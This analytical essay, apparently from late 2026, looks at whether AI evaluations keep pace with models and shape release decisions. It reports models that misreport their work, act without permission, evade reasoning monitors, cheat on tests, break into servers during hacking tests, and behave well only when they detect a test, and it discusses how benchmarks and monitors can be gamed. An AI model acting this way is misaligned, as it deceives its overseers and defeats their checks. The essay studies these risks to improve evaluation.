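### Standards that last longer than the models

Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, while a leading AI model may have a successor within months. The 2026 CASP round released its first proteins at the end of April and presented its results seven months later. An AI contest on that timetable would often judge models their makers had already replaced. The last two editions of the testing Standards came out 15 years apart, which would be far too slow if they had to name particular models or benchmarks.

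Protein researchers also have a faster scheme. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* describes CAMEO, which tests prediction servers every week. This is possible because software makes and scores the predictions. AI evaluators could run many capability tests the same way if they had a steady supply of unpublished questions. Tests that need experts to read transcripts would be much harder to speed up.

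Rules about procedure also go out of date more slowly than test questions do. The 2005 registration rule applies to drugs invented since then because it governs when researchers must state their plans, not what they test. A rule that evaluators must name the main measure before running a test, or record the harness and settings, would likewise apply to next year's models. The thresholds for what counts as dangerous, and the tests used to detect it, would need revising much more often.

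## Does a larger evaluation field make AI safer, and can it keep up?

Keeping tests and danger thresholds up to date takes people and money that could go to other safety work. The case for spending them on evaluation is that a larger field produces better tests, companies and governments learn more from those tests, and what they learn leads them to make different decisions that prevent harm.

Suppose 20 new models a year have a serious fault. Tests find the fault in 12 of them, and developers fix or withhold half of those, or six. If better tests found 18, developers would fix or withhold nine at the same rate. They would also reach nine with the existing tests if they acted on three-quarters of the faults found. More money for tests is therefore a good investment only if people act on the results, or if the money also makes them more likely to.

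### Do the results change what people know?

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls their report the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm among people who fear an AI takeover. It adds that some observers who used to be more sceptical have partly changed their minds.

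Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The assessment clearly affected what people believe, but largely through METR's reputation.

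### Do the results change decisions?

The best example of a test result stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

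OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had become less "lazy" but was not reliable enough to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle, in an interview reproduced in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

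Giving up a more capable model the day before its annual developer conference was probably a sacrifice for OpenAI, so this is good evidence that tests can affect a major decision. It is weaker evidence for funding outside evaluators, because the tests were OpenAI's own. The decision also followed a summer of highly publicised incidents, and OpenAI might have released the same model a year earlier.

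A worrying result can also change how a company releases a model. In August, OpenAI's tests could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, which would let it find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI released the model in September but limited its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

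Other poor results seem to have changed much less:

- GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and under adversarial conditions it could sometimes evade the monitors that look for misbehaviour. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes this decline alongside an improvement, which is that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI released it anyway.
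- Anthropic has a higher risk level for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored so high on the relevant tests that they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said the model couldn't do the job, and did not move it to the higher level.
- AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports. Days later Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, while OpenAI paused some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

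None of these cases shows that a company ignored its evidence. Anthropic's researchers may have been right about Opus 4.6, and by late September both companies were calling for the industry to slow down. But the Opus 4.6 case is troubling because when a test stopped being reassuring, the company relied on the opinions of its own employees instead.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a limit on how much harder a model's reasoning can become to monitor before the company would withhold the model. Companies could set such limits before they run the tests, much as medical researchers have to name a trial's main outcome before enrolling patients. This would make it much easier to see when a poor result had not affected the decision to release a model.

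### Do the decisions prevent harm?

Nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it. Google reportedly changed Gemini after FAR.AI's manipulation tests, which is a smaller but more measurable case. There, an outside test led to a safer model, although the account comes from Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI.

Withholding a model from the public also doesn't restrict its use inside the company. Many of the known security incidents at OpenAI involved internal models that it never meant to release. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before it is used internally.

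Testing can itself cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were trying to complete a cybersecurity test. The actions AISI recorded included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A larger field would run more tests like these, so it needs better containment as well as more evaluators.

The Hugging Face break-in may have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than any test score did. OpenAI says it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards and held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that it grew faster after the company's response to the incident. Evaluation would be most valuable if it could prompt such changes before an accident.

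### Do published tests speed up AI?

A test of models' capabilities also gives companies a score to compete on. METR's time-horizon chart, for example, measures how well models complete long tasks on their own, including machine-learning work. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other on the chart, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising. People worried about AI that improves itself might strongly prefer that companies pursue a different goal, since models that are better at machine-learning work could help build their successors.

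Companies may also train models to do well on a test without making them much better at real work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, which the leading models of 2025 had reached, and that the task topics were public. Solving two more of those tasks would raise a model's success rate in that range by about 14 percentage points. A company could cause such a rise by accident if it trained on similar problems for other reasons.

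The reply is that, even before METR's measurements, companies wanted agents that could work for hours because customers will pay for them. The public and lawmakers knew much less than companies did about how fast models were improving, so they gained more from the chart. The reply seems right about companies' main motive. The chart may still have helped them raise money, but nobody has measured how much.

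Training a model to pass a safety test is different, because evaluators want a model that cheats less. The danger is that the model learns to recognise the test and behaves well only while being tested.

### Do safety scores just measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore build a larger model and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

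Suppose each extra point of general ability across existing models goes with 0.8 extra points on a safety benchmark. A new model gains 15 points in ability and 14 in safety. The usual pattern accounts for 12 of the 14 points, so at most two appear to come from safety work. Evaluators could report this remainder next to the raw score.

Later evidence suggests that the problem depends on the test. In Desai and colleagues' comparison, BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning ability, but safety benchmarks often gave conflicting results, which they wouldn't do if they all measured general ability. More capable models can also score worse on tests of agents' behaviour. GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5.5 at physics but cheated far more in CheatBench, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest.

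A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with model capability. If more capable models give fewer wrong answers about drug doses, patients benefit whatever the cause. But such a benchmark is a poor reason to fund safety research, because the scores would probably rise without that research.

### Should evaluators build safeguards instead?

Testing can also make a model seem approved without making it safer. A customer who reads that outside experts examined a model may assume they approved it, even if the experts wrote in their report that they had only a few days. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient. Evaluators can reduce the risk by stating which faults their tests could have missed, but they can't control how a company advertises the result.

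This supports the argument that skilled people would do more good by building safeguards. In the example of 20 faulty models, tests miss eight of the faults. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions might prevent harm from those eight, because it can work even if nobody found the fault before release.

But safeguards need testing too. OpenAI's evidence that GPT-6 Astra is harder to trick into breaking its rules comes from the company's own tests and from attacks by people inside and outside the company. Some evaluators already build safeguards as well. METR's *Notes* describes a monitor that METR staff built to make their own evaluations safer, and gives the evidence for each claim that must hold for the monitor to work. People who are good at breaking safeguards are probably more useful as evaluators, but anyone who would otherwise write one more multiple-choice safety benchmark should probably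 build safeguards instead.

### How METR measures long tasks

Even a field that influences decisions will be of little use if its tests can't measure the newest models. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to keep up. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve:

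P(success) = σ(β(log H − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the formula for test-takers' ability. H is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. It is also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

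When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that software can check.

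The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the newer trend continues, the horizon will reach about 270 hours by late 2027, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

### What it costs to compare models with people

A longer horizon requires longer tasks, and someone has to do those tasks for comparison. Suppose METR wants 50 new tasks with two people attempting each one, and pays $150 an hour, the rate it assumed for skilled work in another study according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*:

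| Human time per task | Total hours of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 200 | $30,000 |
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $480,000 |
| 256 hours | 25,600 | $3.84 million |

METR generally calculates human times from successful attempts only, so if half the attempts failed, the 32-hour set would cost nearly $1 million. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that such a set could easily cost more than a million dollars before counting the work of creating the tasks.

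METR's recent donations would cover this, but time is a harder limit. One attempt at a 256-hour task takes more than six weeks of full-time work. At the current rate, the models' horizon would grow by about a third over those weeks, so the tasks could be too easy by the time the comparison was finished.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-Bench, a set of research tasks on which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The evaluators used a shortcut for the "32-hour" human result, taking the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. Four people who each start from nothing can't build on each other's progress, so this result may be a poor guide to what one person could do in 32 hours.

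Without enough long tasks, the estimates become very imprecise. Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's older task set. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. Each evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, about as long as the notice outside testers often get before a release.

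### Does the horizon describe real work?

A model's score on METR's tasks may be a poor measure of how much of an ordinary job it can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR compared models with a small, biased sample of people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as those that take 30. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, so a steady rise on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean that models are improving at a steady rate.

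Data from inside companies show much shorter horizons. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Part of the gap may exist because METR compares agents with contractors who are new to each task, and an expert who knows the project could finish much faster.

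At 3.6 months per doubling, a ninefold gap equals less than a year of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. If so, METR's chart will become a worse guide to real work each month. But OpenAI's agents are also improving quickly. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October.

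Measuring judgement is harder still, because software can't check the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So for now, evaluators can't leave test design to models.

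Evaluators can do without a full human comparison, but each alternative has a weakness. Studies of how much AI helps people do real work take months. Evaluators can also give several models the same unsolved mathematics problem, but once someone publishes a solution, later models may have seen it.

METR has also tried comparing costs. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 to make the training of a small language model 1% faster, then measured how much improvement AI agents achieved for the same money. This avoids a simple pass or fail, but the $2,500 figure comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. In the post on running out of benchmarks, the METR researcher expects that by mid-2027, no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

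### When models recognise a test

Harder tasks don't solve evaluation awareness. In 2025 METR added false labels to some of GPT-5's tasks, stating what kind of test it was or what behaviour the testers wanted. Ivanov quotes METR's finding that GPT-5 refused more often when the label described a test of dangerous hacking abilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour. GPT-5 rarely mentioned the labels in its final answers, so someone who read only the answers would have missed the reason.

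The evidence from 2026 is more worrying, and it goes beyond Apollo Research's difficulty in testing Opus 4.6. In November, METR staff had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models were getting better at telling the two kinds apart. Models often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot (a planted temptation to misbehave). A model that can tell the tests apart could show its full ability in capability tests and its best behaviour in alignment tests.

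A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Researchers can check whether recognition affects behaviour by altering the model's internal workings. Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to noticing fake or suspicious material. According to Longterm Wiki, the model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test, although suppressing the features may have disrupted the model in other ways. In CheatBench, by contrast, agents that suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than the others.

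Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous tendency and an alignment test catches 18 of them. Of the 82 that pass, two are dangerous, or about 2%. If the dangerous models learn to recognise the test and it catches only six, 14 of the 94 that pass are dangerous, or about 15%. Passing is then only weak evidence that a model is safe, since 20% of the models were dangerous to begin with.

Researchers differ on how close the field is to this point. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that we often can't infer much about other settings from test results. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue any very long-term goal beyond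 their current task. Stosz considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

These views are compatible. Mallen describes current models, Selsam describes a trend, and results can be the best evidence available and still not be good enough. If Mallen is right, evaluators still have some time to develop methods that don't depend on fooling the model.

Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model could evade an alignment test, for example by noticing the test or working out what the monitor looks for. A clean result would be fairly reassuring only if the model is bad at this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) partly does this. It tests whether models sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and separately whether they can distinguish such tests from real use.

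Evaluators can also make tests more realistic by building them from real tasks, but models may learn to recognise those too. Monitoring real use avoids fake settings, though it may catch a fault only after the fault has done damage. Testing safeguards depends less on the model's honesty, because evaluators can tell a model to get past a monitor and see whether it succeeds. A model could still fail on purpose, so people should try to get past the monitor as well.
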